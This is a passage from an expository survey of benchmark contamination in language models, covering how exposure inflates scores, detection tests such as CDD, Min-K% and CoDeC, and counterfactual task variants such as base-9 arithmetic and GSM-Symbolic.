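| Singh | 7 and 31 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | A link between a key and a value | Effects of 2.8 to 10.3 points remained |
| Opoku and Banahene | Four models from different families | Fine-tuning | Original wording of arithmetic problems | 19 of 25 points remained on paraphrases |
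| Spiesberger and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Problems, often with worked reasoning | Large gains on unseen MuSR mysteries |

Differences in model ability probably explain some of this. To use a stored answer on a reworded problem, a model has to recognize that the problem is the same. The models of Schaeffer and colleagues could barely do mathematics, so rewording a sentence may have been enough to stop them from retrieving the solution. More capable models already represent some of what a problem means and may connect a stored answer to that meaning.

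Training stage could matter for the same reason. The small models had to learn language and store the solutions in the same run. Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned language, and it often trains mainly on the answers. Singh, for example, calculated the training loss only on the answer.

The content of the training examples also limits what can carry over. A stored solution to one problem doesn't help when the numbers change. A link between a key and a value works wherever the key appears, and worked reasoning can teach a method that applies to problems the model has never seen. Even in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, combining three kinds of rewording in the ZebraLogic duplicates reduced accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points, perhaps because the training puzzles had become too different from the test.

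These explanations are plausible, but no one has tested them separately. The studies differ in model size, training stage and content at once. To separate the causes, researchers would have to expose models of several sizes to the same problems, both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning, with only the answers in some runs and worked solutions in others.

### What a corrected score would require

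Rearranging the earlier formula gives the score a model would have reached without exposure:

score without exposure = observed score − p × e − (1 − p) × s

Finding p requires a search of the training data that also catches semantic duplicates. Even then, the result can depend on how broadly "duplicate" is defined. The values of e and s depend on the model, the number of repetitions and how much training followed them, so results from another model are a poor substitute. In the compute-optimal models of Bordt and colleagues, four insertions added 6 to 16 points, but in OLMo-2-1B, which had much more training, they added about 1 point.

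Developers sometimes compare a model's accuracy on benchmark questions that overlap with its training data and on questions that don't. Bordt and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 used this method to estimate that contamination could have added up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. But questions that appear on many websites may also be easier or more familiar for other reasons, which would make the estimate too high. Any gain that spreads to questions without overlap makes the estimate too low, because it raises the baseline.

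Comparing original questions with paraphrases keeps the difficulty more nearly equal, but it removes only the part of the effect that depends on wording. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, this would have corrected for 6 of the 25 points. The correction can also go in the wrong direction. Opoku and Banahene cite *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), in which models trained on paraphrased test questions scored about 9 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for a clean model. Because that difference is negative, subtracting it would have raised the contaminated score. Contamination affects rankings less if exposure raises all the models' scores by similar amounts, and Xiao and Cheng found that it rarely changed the order.

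A full correction therefore needs a version of the same model trained without the material, or experiments similar enough to estimate that version's score. Without either, the range of possible corrected scores can be very wide. Suppose a model scores 80%, and a quarter of the questions appeared four times in its training data. If exposure added 1 point to the score on those questions and nothing to the others, the corrected score is 79.75%. If it added 16 points on those questions alone, the corrected score is 76%. If the 16-point gain spread to every question, as the gains on MuSR did, the corrected score is 64%.

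## Looking for contamination when the training data are hidden

Correcting a benchmark score for contamination requires knowing what was in the training data, which most developers do not publish. Outside evaluators have only the finished model, and the tests they can run depend on how much access the developer gives. Some services return only text, while others also report the probability of each token. If the developer has released the model's weights, evaluators can also examine its internal calculations. At every level of access, a result that suggests memorization can have other causes.

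### Answers that barely vary

An evaluator who can see only a model's text output can ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers differ. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a test, called CDD (contamination detection via output distribution). It assumes that a model trained on an answer will keep producing nearly the same text.

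The evaluator generates one answer at temperature 0 and 50 more at a temperature of 0.8, cutting each off at 100 tokens. The edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The score is the share of samples close to the first answer:

peakedness = (samples with an edit distance of at most 0.05 × l) / (all samples)

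Here l is the length of the longest answer. CDD flags the question if the peakedness is above 0.01. If the longest answer has 100 tokens and 12 of the 50 samples are within five edits of the first answer, the peakedness is 0.24. A single close sample gives 0.02, which is enough for a flag.

Dong and colleagues argue that such repetition is very unlikely without memorization. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a model reproduces a given 100-token answer in about 0.6% of attempts. But the figure is about 60% for a ten-token answer, and it also rises steeply when each token is more probable. A short or routine answer can therefore look contaminated.

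In tests on models fine-tuned with HumanEval or GSM8K questions, CDD was right in about 71% of cases, while the best alternative reached 56% on programming and 66% on arithmetic. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) found CDD much less accurate on Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. When Sela fine-tuned the largest one on ten copies of GSM8K questions using a small adapter, CDD was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and perplexity was right 78% of the time. The model had learned from the questions, but its answers still varied. CDD reached 96% when all of the model's parameters were trained instead. With one copy of each question, CDD stayed between 50% and 53% in all nine conditions.

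Sela counts a method as better than chance above 55%. Perplexity passed that cutoff in 26 of 27 conditions and CDD in 7. The cutoff is too low for HumanEval. Sela appears to have chosen each method's best threshold on the test items themselves, and with only 64 problems even a meaningless score would average about 57% this way. The larger differences are not in doubt, but an evaluator who gets only text can't use perplexity, because it requires token probabilities.

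### The least likely words

The best-known test that uses token probabilities is Min-K%, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. A text that a model has never seen usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities. Training on the text should raise those probabilities in particular. The evaluator calculates the probability of every token, keeps the least likely k% and averages their logarithms:

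Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ over tokens t in S of log₂ p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

S is the set of the k% least likely tokens, and Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. In a ten-token sentence, S then contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 1/1,024 and 1/256, the score, which is their average base-2 log probability, is (−10 − 8)/2 = −9. If training on the sentence raises the probabilities to 1/16 and 1/4, the score rises to −3. Suppose the other eight tokens each have probability 1/2 in both cases. The average over all ten tokens then rises only from −2.6 to −1.4, so the effect of training is much easier to detect in the two unlikely tokens.

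Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events. Articles from before 2017 were presumably in the models' training data, and articles from 2023 onward could not have been. The method's average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

Some texts are easy to predict without training on them. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words. Conversely, a training text with rare tokens can look new, as *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for how predictable each position is. In the notation of *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), it replaces each log-probability with

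z = (log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model gives to all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating them requires the model's full list of probabilities at each position, which many commercial services do not provide. *Gap-K%* (2026), another test at this level of access, uses the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

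### When the date gives the answer away

The two groups of Wikipedia articles differ in age as well as in whether the models trained on them. An article that mentions the year 2023 cannot have been in a 2022 training set, and anyone can tell this without access to the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple methods using only the texts separated training texts from others better than published membership tests did, even on collections whose designers had tried to remove such differences. A good result on these collections therefore does not show that a test detects memorization.

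Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured the problem on documents from the committee that sets US interest rates. They searched OLMo 2's public training corpus for 14-word passages from each document. The corpus contained passages from almost all of the committee's short statements up to 2022 but from only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. Min-K% separated statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83, so across the whole collection it would seem to detect training texts. Among documents of the same type and year, its AUC for separating those found in the corpus from the rest was 0.54, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. (The model may have seen some of the missing documents in another form, which would also pull the result toward 0.5.)

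Chance can be the wrong baseline even for questions about facts. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. A model whose training data ended in 2011 reached an AUC of about 0.6 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. Its training data could not have contained the answers, but its guesses happened to match long periods of strong or weak growth. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the full set of quarters, so only part of their advantage over 0.5 is evidence of memory.

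A remedy is to run the same test on a control model that cannot have seen the data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables, and counts as evidence only the amount by which the suspect model's result exceeds the control's. If a test is right 70% of the time on the suspect model and 64% on the control, only the 6-point difference can come from training on the data.

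### Adding a related example to the prompt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use a change in probability instead of its level. Their test, CoDeC, calculates the average log-probability of the tokens in a benchmark item, then puts another item from the same benchmark in front of it and repeats the calculation. If the benchmark is new to the model, the added item reveals its format and style, so the probability usually rises. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the added item reveals little and may interfere with what the model has stored. The score is the share of items that become less probable:

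CoDeC score = (number of items with Δ < 0) / (number of items)

Δ = average log-probability with the added item − average log-probability without it

The table gives invented values for five items.

| Item | Alone | After another item | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.9 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| D | −1.2 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Three of the five values are negative, so the score is 60%. The average level of the probabilities does not affect the score, which makes scores easier to compare between models.

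Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC distinguished datasets the models had trained on from those they had not with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. The unseen datasets were again newer and often of a different kind, so this result alone could mislead. Fine-tuning gave better evidence because the researchers could compare the same dataset before and after training. When they fine-tuned four models on various datasets, the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time.

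Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, especially very varied ones, where the added item is mostly noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

A very high CoDeC score does not show that a model has stored the items. A model fine-tuned on some questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. In OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets were already close to their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 training steps. The model had then seen only about 2% of its training data, so if the order was random, most of the tested texts were probably new to it. CoDeC therefore seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can come from closely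 related training data.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, conclude from the score that much of the MATH test set is solvable by recall. Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K, against 14.9% and 1.3% for an older Pythia model. The comparison suggests that Qwen3 is more familiar with such problems, but the score counts items that became less probable, whether or not the model can recite them. A model trained on a lot of other competition mathematics could get the same result.

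Their data also show that a low score can mislead. They made a variant of GSM8K that keeps the word problems but redefines the arithmetic operations. All five models scored 0.0% on it, even though any model that had seen the original problems had seen most of this text. The added item probably helped because it showed how to use the new operations.

### Text from before and after the cutoff

If a model has stored some of its training data, it should compress text from before its training cutoff better than later text. The drop that Li and colleagues found in LLaMA's compression of news could also have other causes. Their comparison included gzip, a file compressor with no training data, which serves as a control. Gzip compressed BBC news from 2023 to 37.3% of its original size, compared with about 36.5% for news from 2017–2022. That is a relative increase of 2%, compared with 10% for the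 largest LLaMA model. The articles themselves had therefore changed in some way, but gzip detects only simple repetition, so its result doesn't measure how much harder they had become for a language model to compress.

On Wikipedia, gzip did slightly better in 2023, while the largest LLaMA model rose from about 3.6% to 4.7%. Smaller LLaMA models rose less, which fits the finding that larger models store more. On scientific papers, no model did worse after the cutoff. The new papers cannot all have been in the training data, so steady performance is not evidence that a model had seen the later text.

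A second language model whose training data cover both periods provides a closer control:

excess change = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

If the compression rate rises from 8.0% on earlier text to 8.6% on later text for the model under test, and from 7.8% to 8.1% for the control, the excess change is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the control's change removes the effect of anything that makes the later text harder for both models. The remainder still combines the effect of not having stored the later text with the effect of not knowing about new people and events.

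The successor to this work mostly avoids the comparison by using only new text. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 samples in July 2026 and measured how well 80 models compressed them:

compression rate = 100 × code length in bits / (8 × number of bytes)

A 1,000-byte text with a code length of 600 bits has a compression rate of 7.5%. Among the 25 models in the main results, Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average rate, 6.00%. Models that compressed the technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU. Tan and colleagues warn that a test on recently published text can still be contaminated, since new pages can repeat old material.

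Their results also show that compression rate depends strongly on the subject. Gemma compressed C++ code to 3.16% of its original size but English fiction only to 9.17%. Suppose an evaluator's collection is half code and half fiction before the cutoff, and 40% code and 60% fiction after it. The average rate would rise from about 6.2% to 6.8%, even if the model had stored none of the text.

Evaluators can also compare accuracy on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff, but the result depends on how they write the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were on average 2.2 points more accurate on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When the researchers removed words from abstracts and asked models to fill them in, accuracy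 was usually lower for papers published after the cutoff, by 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B on one set of papers. Rewriting problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark sorted by date, removed a drop in accuracy after the cutoff that earlier work had reported. Remembering an abstract's wording helps a model fill in missing words much more than it helps it derive a result, so the lack of a drop on the multi-step questions does not show that the papers were absent from the training data.

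### Looking inside the model

With access to the weights, researchers can track how an answer develops through the series of layers that process a language model's input. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, calculate which digit would be most probable in a numerical answer if the model stopped after each layer. They then use a small classifier to detect items on which the model settles on a digit unusually early.

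He and colleagues counted a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its text from part of it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier flagged 95.6% of contaminated problems and 5.6% of clean ones. The rates fell to 63.1% and 2.2% when the problems were reworded, and to 20.0% and 1.5% when they were translated into French. The contaminated problems came from older competitions and benchmarks than the clean ones, so the classifier may have partly learned differences between the sources.

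A second experiment avoids this confound by testing the same problems before and after training. Fine-tuning on the problems raised the share that the classifier flagged from 2.2% to 45.1%. After fine-tuning, the model could reconstruct 78.5% of them word for word. The signal does respond to training on the problems, but the classifier still missed more than half of them.

### Reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models trained to write out long solutions before answering. They trained models on a random half of the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then checked whether the methods could tell that half from the other. Because both halves come from the same benchmark, differences in date or style cannot explain a method's success.

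In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other training data plus benchmark questions with solutions from a stronger model. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned on the other data alone. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, using only clean questions. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions as the last step of training. The table gives average AUCs for four of the methods.

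| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after contamination | The same model after reinforcement learning | Four reasoning models contaminated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| LiRA, which uses a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning weakened the signals of contamination, but much of the benefit remained. After the same reinforcement learning, the contaminated model scored 45.6% and the clean model 40.5%. This 5.1-point advantage is a fairer measure than the 7.1 points Wang and colleagues report, because they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. The advantage before reinforcement learning was 8.8 points, so some of the benefit may have faded along with the signals.

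Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker signals mainly to how common reinforcement learning methods weight their updates, which brings the model's confidence on unseen questions closer to its confidence on seen ones. Extra fine-tuning on clean data did not have this effect, so more training alone does not explain it.

In the second experiment, contamination raised one model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most detection methods did little better than guessing. The training had raised the model's confidence by similar amounts on the seen and unseen halves of each benchmark. A method that looks for a difference between the two will fail when training on some questions also helps with the rest, as it did with the MuSR murder mysteries. The methods also had to score the models' own responses, because an outside evaluator would not have the worked solutions used in training.

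Wang and colleagues did not test CoDeC. It might give a high score in this situation because it measures familiarity with a benchmark as a whole, but for the same reason it could not identify the contaminated half.

### How many flagged items are contaminated

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the items it flags if contamination is rare. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 5% of them contaminated, and a test flags 80% of contaminated items and 10% of clean ones. It will flag 40 of the 50 contaminated items and 95 of the 950 clean ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged items, or about 30%, are then contaminated. In general,

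share of flagged items that are contaminated = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of contaminated items, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Lowering f to 1% raises the result to 81%. If half of the items were contaminated, it would be 89% even with the original false alarm rate. An evaluator who deletes all the flagged items from the first benchmark removes 95 good questions and leaves 10 contaminated ones.

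The same numbers can still give an estimate for the benchmark as a whole. If the test flags a share q of all items, then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Here q is 13.5%, so p = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. If f is 12%, the same 135 flags give an estimate of about 2%, and if f is 13.5%, they give an estimate of zero. Testing more items reduces random error but does not correct a false alarm rate measured on texts of the wrong age or style.

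### What an evaluator can report

A positive result lets the evaluator report that the benchmark is more familiar to the model than comparable unseen material, by how much, and how often the test is also positive for a model that cannot have seen the benchmark. If the comparison material matches the benchmark in date, subject and format, direct exposure becomes a more likely explanation, although related training data could still explain the result. Long word-for-word output of distinctive test items is stronger evidence that the model has stored their text. None of these results shows how much exposure raised the score, because the effect varies so much between models.

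A negative result does not rule out contamination, because models trained on typical amounts of data can give a loss-based test almost no signal even for texts they have seen, as the formula of Morris and colleagues predicts. A useful report therefore states the smallest exposure the test could have detected. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can estimate this by fine-tuning a copy on a known number of benchmark items and running the test again, although items seen early in training may leave a weaker trace than items seen during fine-tuning.

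Arunkumar and colleagues report such a limit for a related question, whether models' memory of later events improved their forecasts of US economic growth. The measured improvements were at most 3.4%, and none was statistically significant. But their test could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model, so they do not conclude that memory had no effect.

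## Changing the task or the weights so that a stored answer stops helping

A detection test can suggest that a model has seen a question, but the model may be able to answer it without the stored answer. To find out, evaluators can change the question so that the stored answer is wrong but the same method still solves it. If accuracy stays the same, the model did not need the stored answers. If accuracy falls, it may have relied on them, but the changed questions may also be harder.

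### Four ways to change a question

Suppose a model has stored the answer to this problem: "Ana has 35 apples and buys 48 more. How many does she have?"

| Change | New version | Correct answer | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ana buys 48 apples to add to her 35. What is the total? | 83 | Whether the model depends on the original wording |
| New numbers | Ana has 37 apples and buys 56 more | 93 | Whether the model can apply the method to other values |
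| New rule | The original problem, with all numbers in base 9 | 84 | Whether the method works outside the usual conditions |
| Irrelevant text | The original problem, plus "Five of the apples are small" | 83 | Whether the model can tell which information matters |

In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 5 + 8 is one nine and four ones, so the last digit is 4. Adding the carried 1 to 3 + 4 makes the first digit 8.

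Only the new numbers and the new rule make the stored answer wrong. A model that recognizes the reworded problem can still answer it from memory. A model that recited 83 would also pass the test with irrelevant text, so failing that test points to some other weakness, such as a tendency to use every number in a problem. A memorized worked solution can still help when the numbers change, because the model can substitute the new values into it.

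### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. A model might fail simply because it had not understood the new rule, so they also asked easy questions about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

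| Task | New rule | Usual rule | New rule, accuracy | Easy questions about the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

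GPT-4 scored close to the 50% that guessing gives on the chess task, so it had almost no usable skill under the new rule. It added in base 9 far better than guessing would, so part of its ability to add carried over.

GPT-4's accuracy on sums in bases other than 10 seems to have depended more on how familiar the base was than on how hard the sums were. It scored 74.0% in base 16, 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the training data probably contain many more examples of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other bases may be harder in themselves. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But this kind of difficulty does not explain the ranking, because GPT-4 scored highest in base 16, which needs six extra digits.

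Worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap. With 16 of them, GPT-4 reached 99.9% in base 8, the same as in base 10, and 88.4% in base 9. Sixteen two-digit additions contain at most 32 of the 81 single-digit sums in base 9, so the examples could not have supplied the whole addition table. GPT-4 must already have been able to do most of the procedure, so the examples elicited an ability more than they taught one, in the terms used for excess description length. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore underestimate what a model has learned.

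### A score for logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights, then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann is the knave and Bob is the knight. A program can make such changes while keeping the puzzle the same size, and check that the new answer differs from the old one.

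Their memorization score combines accuracy with how often a small change makes the model fail:

score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a small change

If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and fails a quarter of those 80 after the change, the score is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The score includes accuracy because a model that solves nothing has shown no memorization. A low score is therefore a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

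A model can score above zero without memorizing. Suppose it reasons its way to the right answer 80% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. It also fails 20% of the changed puzzles, so its score is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, almost as high as in the example. The score therefore needs a baseline. Xie and colleagues provide one by also measuring the score on puzzles the model has not trained on.

Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned, usually on 1,000 puzzles at a time. The score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Scores were generally lower on unseen puzzles of the same kind, so exposure to the training puzzles accounts for part of the result. Changing a statement hurt the models' performance more than rewording the puzzle did.

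One change made knights the liars and knaves the truth-tellers, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A model that ignores the new definitions gives exactly the reverse of the right answer, so the model may have failed to follow the instruction rather than failed to reason. Easy questions about each rule, like those Wu and colleagues asked, would help distinguish these two explanations.

The memorization score rose during training, but so did accuracy on unseen puzzles. Both can rise because the score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves at first but fails after a change. Suppose a model first solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change, for a score of 0.24. Later it solves 95% and fails half of those, for a score of about 0.48. The score has doubled, but the share of puzzles it solves both before and after the change has risen from 6% to almost 48%.

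The best evidence that the models learned a method is a larger run in which Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it the answers without reasoning steps. The model then solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so the model could have stored at most a tiny fraction of them.

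### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also tested versions with extra steps and versions with an added clause that does not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses that matter | One clause that does not matter |
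|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem is the most direct test for stored answers, and it lowered accuracy only slightly. Changing the numbers generally had a larger effect than changing only the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination may explain why most models did better on the original problems. But with only 100 original problems, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the researchers concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer.

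The large drops came from the irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. The drop remained in most of the models that were shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

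Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi mistake does look like a learned habit of using all the information given, but such a habit is not a stored answer. It is also sensible for school problems, which rarely include useless facts. One problem in the paper asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". A student might well think the inflation rate was supposed to matter.

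These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was already narrowing among those. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 19. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person knight-and-knave puzzles, while no other model that Xie and colleagues tested without fine-tuning exceeded 11%. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, so these older scores don't indicate what current models can do.

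### Memorization advantage in code models

*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to eight open code models of 7 to 33 billion parameters and 19 benchmarks. It defines memorization advantage as the difference between a model's performance on inputs in its training data and on similar inputs outside it. Most of the training data was unknown, so the researchers measured sensitivity to small changes instead.

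For tasks described in English, another language model paraphrased the description. For tasks that start from code, the researchers replaced variable names with random ones. They made five versions of each item, in order of increasing change, and collected three answers to each prompt. The sensitivity of an item is the largest drop in average performance from one level to the next:

sensitivity = maximum over j of (performance at level j − performance at level j + 1)

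If performance at successive levels is 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the sensitivity is 0.45, the drop from the second level to the third. A steady decline from 0.90 to 0.30 in four equal steps gives 0.15. The method assumes that performance drops suddenly when the model has memorized the items and gradually when it has a general skill.

Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 on code generation. The exception was StarCoder, at about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. According to Djiré and colleagues, StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the test flagged a benchmark the model had seen. But they also list CodeContest, another of the 19 benchmarks, as part of that data, and StarCoder's sensitivity was not unusually high there. These two cases are too few to show how reliable the test is.

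Researchers have long suspected that two other benchmarks, Defects4J (bugs in Java programs) and CVEFixes (security flaws and their repairs), leaked into training data. Defects4J had a sensitivity of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other repair benchmarks, and CVEFixes stayed below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues take these low values as a sign that the models may have generalized.

Low sensitivity has other possible causes. A model that gives the same verdict on every program has a sensitivity of zero, whether or not its verdicts are right. A model may also have seen so many copies of an item that it still recognizes a changed version, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model with gaps in its knowledge may fail on small changes without having memorized anything. Sensitivity was 0.4 to 0.7 for generating tests for a program and below 0.3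 for summarizing code, a difference that may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than exposure.

### A paraphrase audit of MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B from 2025, on 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question, one a paraphrase and one that referred to important people or things indirectly.

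| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average drop from the original to the indirect version is 7.0 points. But the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions and a drop of 11.5 points. The subjects had almost equal numbers of questions, so the two averages should be nearly the same, and at least one must be wrong. DeepSeek-R1's scores are also suspiciously close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the scoring program may have misread the model's answers. Reddy and Karmakar instead attribute the scores to a distinctive kind of memorization.

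The scores for Llama and Qwen may have dropped by 13 to 15 points simply because the indirect versions are harder. If a question replaces "Abraham Lincoln" with "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation", the model has to identify Lincoln before it can answer the original question. An automatic paraphrase can also lose a detail that the answer depends on, especially in a long legal scenario.

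Reddy and Karmakar argue that the drops in the paraphrase test were larger where contamination was higher. The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, which they describe as among the most contaminated subjects in their web search for MMLU questions. But they tested Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, and neither is among the 15 most contaminated subjects on their own list. That search covered only nine questions per subject. It also found the highest contamination in the science and mathematics category, yet mathematics fell by only 5.1 points in the paraphrase test and biology by 8.3.

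A third experiment tested whether the models could restore a missing word in a question or a missing wrong answer option. It flagged 72.5% of 513 questions as memorized. Models restored the exact word 47.4% of the time, which the paper compares with a 0.002% chance of picking it at random. A model competent in English and the subject can often fill such a gap in a question it has never seen, so the rate on newly written questions would be a better baseline.

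### Separating memory from difficulty

Human baselines can show whether a change makes a task harder for people, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues measured one. Wu and colleagues suppose that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suppose that new names would not affect a student who understood the mathematics. Testing people under the same conditions would check these suppositions. It would not establish whether the change makes the task harder for models, because people and models can find different things hard.

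Matching the difficulty of the two versions is easier with generated problems. Xie and colleagues could replace one statement in a puzzle with another of similar complexity, and Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range. Difficulty is harder to match when a rule changes, because the new task can have the same number of steps and still be much less familiar.

The most direct control is a version of the same model that never saw the original questions. If the changed questions are harder, this model's accuracy should fall too. Subtracting its drop leaves the part that depends on exposure:

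drop due to exposure = (original − changed, exposed model) − (original − changed, unexposed model)

Suppose changing the questions lowers the exposed model's accuracy from 90% to 70% and the unexposed model's from 75% to 68%. The drop due to exposure is then 20 − 7 = 13 points. This equals the 15-point gain from exposure on the original questions minus the 2-point gain on the changed ones, so the control leaves out any benefit of exposure that carries over to the changed questions. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, most of the benefit carried over. The control also fails if the unexposed model can barely do the task, as with Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models on MATH.

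Comparing seen and unseen puzzles within one model, as Xie and colleagues did, takes less compute because it needs no second model. It works well if the evaluator assigns puzzles to the two groups at random. If the model is already trained and its training data is unknown, newly written questions can serve as the unseen group, but they must match the originals in difficulty and style.

### Removing weights that support recitation

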